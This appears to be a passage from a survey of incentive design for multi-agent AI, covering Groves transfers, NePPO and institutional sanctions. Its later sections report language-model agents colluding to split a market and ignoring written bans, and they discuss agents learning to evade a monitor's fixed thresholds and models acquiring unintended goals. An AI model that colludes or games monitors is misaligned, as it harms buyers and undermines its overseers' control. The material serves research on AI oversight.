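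### Transfers between systems with their own interests

Difference rewards replace an agent's reward. Groves transfers, named after the economist Theodore Groves, leave it in place and add a payment. For a game with actions, the transfer to player i is

tᵢ(a) = Σ_{j≠i} uⱼ(a) + hᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where hᵢ is any function of the others' actions. Player i's reward plus the transfer is then total welfare plus hᵢ, which player i can't influence, so total welfare is an exact potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, paying each player the other's reward gives both of them the sum of the two rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

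In the original version, players report their values and a central rule picks the outcome with the highest reported total. *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding* (2008) writes out the transfers, which use the others' reports in place of their true rewards. Each player then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Suppose a slot on the computing cluster is worth 6 to one agent and 4 to another. With the usual choice of hᵢ, the first agent wins and pays 4, the value the other agent loses by not getting the slot. If the second agent exaggerated its value to win, it would pay 6 for something worth 4 to it. This rule removes the reason agents had to adjust to each other's bids in the earlier auction, where winners paid their own bids.

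The payments need not add up to zero, so someone may have to cover a deficit or keep a surplus. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) studies ways to return a surplus to the players, but a player's refund cannot depend on its own report. Designers face a similar limit when they choose rewards for a team. Marden and Wierman prove in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* that if rewards must be local, scalable and budget-balanced, no design can guarantee that the best joint action is a pure equilibrium.

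Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, applies Groves-type transfers to AI agents with private costs. A planner defines a loss for the whole system and gives each agent a reward equal to the negative of that loss, plus a term the agent cannot affect. Each agent's payoff is this reward minus its own cost. The potential is then minus the sum of the system loss and all the agents' costs, although the planner never learns those costs. If this sum is strictly convex, the global optimum is the only equilibrium, so equilibrium selection is not a problem. The method requires a known, differentiable loss over numerical actions, which few tasks for language-model agents have. Grassi also leaves open whether the planner's objective reflects human values.

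### Learning a potential that is accurate in one place

Near-potential policy optimisation, the method in *NePPO*, keeps the players' rewards as they are and searches for a Φ whose team equilibrium is nearly stable under those rewards. For each candidate Φ, the method

1. trains all players as a team on Φ, until they reach an equilibrium π of the team game;
2. trains each player's best response to π under its own reward;
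3. adds what the player gains from that response to what Φ loses by it, and calls the sum Fᵢ;
4. adjusts Φ to reduce the largest Fᵢ.

Both parts of Fᵢ are non-negative, because π is an equilibrium under Φ and the response considered is player i's best. So if every Fᵢ is at most α, no player can gain more than α by leaving π.

One experiment shows why stability and welfare have to be separate goals. In a game with two players and two actions each, training both players on their average reward led to an outcome with a total reward of 2.25, but one player could gain 0.5 by deviating. *NePPO* instead found the equilibrium, where the total is 2 and neither player can gain by deviating.

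The researchers then varied this game in steps until it became matching pennies. With *NePPO*, no player could gain more than 0.052 in any version. Players trained independently on their own rewards failed to converge in three of the six versions, and players trained on the average reward could gain up to 1.7. However, each candidate Φ in this test had a single peak at an adjustable joint policy, so choosing Φ amounted to choosing the policy directly. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether the method can discover a common interest.

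A harder test had six agents, some collecting food and others chasing them. An agent could still gain about 11 by deviating from the policies that *NePPO* found, compared with 24 after independent training and 52 after training on the total reward. These gains were estimated by training a best response, so the largest possible gains could be higher. The method has no proof of convergence yet. A designer can steer it towards good outcomes by building a system objective into Φ, but the resulting equilibrium is not guaranteed to be the best one available.

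### Who would have to set the rewards

| Approach | Who has to act | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards | A designer who sets every agent's reward | The objective, and its value without each agent |
| Groves-type transfers | A planner who can pay and charge every agent | The others' rewards or reports of them, and money for any deficit |
| *NePPO* | A trainer who trains all the policies together | Every agent's reward and a simulator |
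| Competition between providers | A user who is free to choose | Providers whose utilities average out close to the user's |

A company that runs a team of its own agents can use the first three methods. Rival developers can't, because none of them sets the others' rewards. They could still adopt policies that a neutral party had found with *NePPO*, though they would have to reveal their rewards first. No developer could then gain much by switching to a different policy while the others kept theirs.

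### Institutions that change incentives

An institution can change the game without access to any player's training. Suppose a platform catches a quarter of defectors and fines each of them 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected fine of 2.5 exceeds the most a player can gain by defecting, so both players cooperate. The fine depends only on a player's own action, so α stays at zero in the one-shot game. Φ is now 0 if both players cooperate, −0.5 if one defects and −2 if both do, so its maximum has moved from mutual defection, the worst outcome, to mutual cooperation, the best.

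Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this approach in *Institutional AI*. They argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour, because models may acquire goals their developers did not intend, treat written rules as non-binding, or collude even when each is aligned on its own. They propose public rules that specify what agents may do, what evidence counts against them and what sanctions follow, with the aim of making compliance each agent's best response.

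A companion paper tests the idea on collusion, where cooperation between agents is the problem. In the Cournot game that Yao and colleagues studied, agents that each cut their quantity from 5 to 3.75 raise their total profit from 50 to 56.25. Consumer surplus, the buyers' gain from trade, falls from 50 to about 28. This would be an improvement under a welfare measure that includes only the agents' rewards.

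In another paper titled *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents run two firms that sold two products over many rounds. The agents could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product. Some pairs had no rules, some had a ban on collusion in their prompts, and some faced an automatic monitor that issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of profits and suspensions. The researchers ran each condition 90 times.

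| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Sanctions reduced the score for all six combinations of models. The written ban had little effect on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents scored higher with it than without it. The paper explains the difference with a deterrence condition, which requires the probability of being caught multiplied by the size of the sanction to be at least the profit from colluding.

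The result is less clear than it appears, because the monitor checked for specialisation and market concentration, and the collusion score measures the same two things. Agents that learned to avoid the monitored signs would have scored better even if buyers were no better off. Profits fell, but some of that drop came from the sanctions themselves. The agents also did not simply comply once they knew the rules, since the monitor took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of what real firms can do.

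The general argument also contains a tension. If training can leave a model with unknown goals, an institution can't be sure that fines will change the model's behavior, because a fine works only if it lowers the reward the agent pursues. Suspension is more robust because it stops an agent from acting, whatever its goals are.

Even so, this approach suits separately trained systems better than methods that set the systems' rewards. The operator of a computing cluster controls the queue, even though it doesn't control its customers' agents. It can charge each agent for the delay it causes others, which approximates a Groves transfer, and exclude agents that break the rules. Where agents interact outside any shared platform, a court or regulator can still fine the companies behind them. The fines give each company a reason to change its own system's reward, which outsiders can't change themselves.
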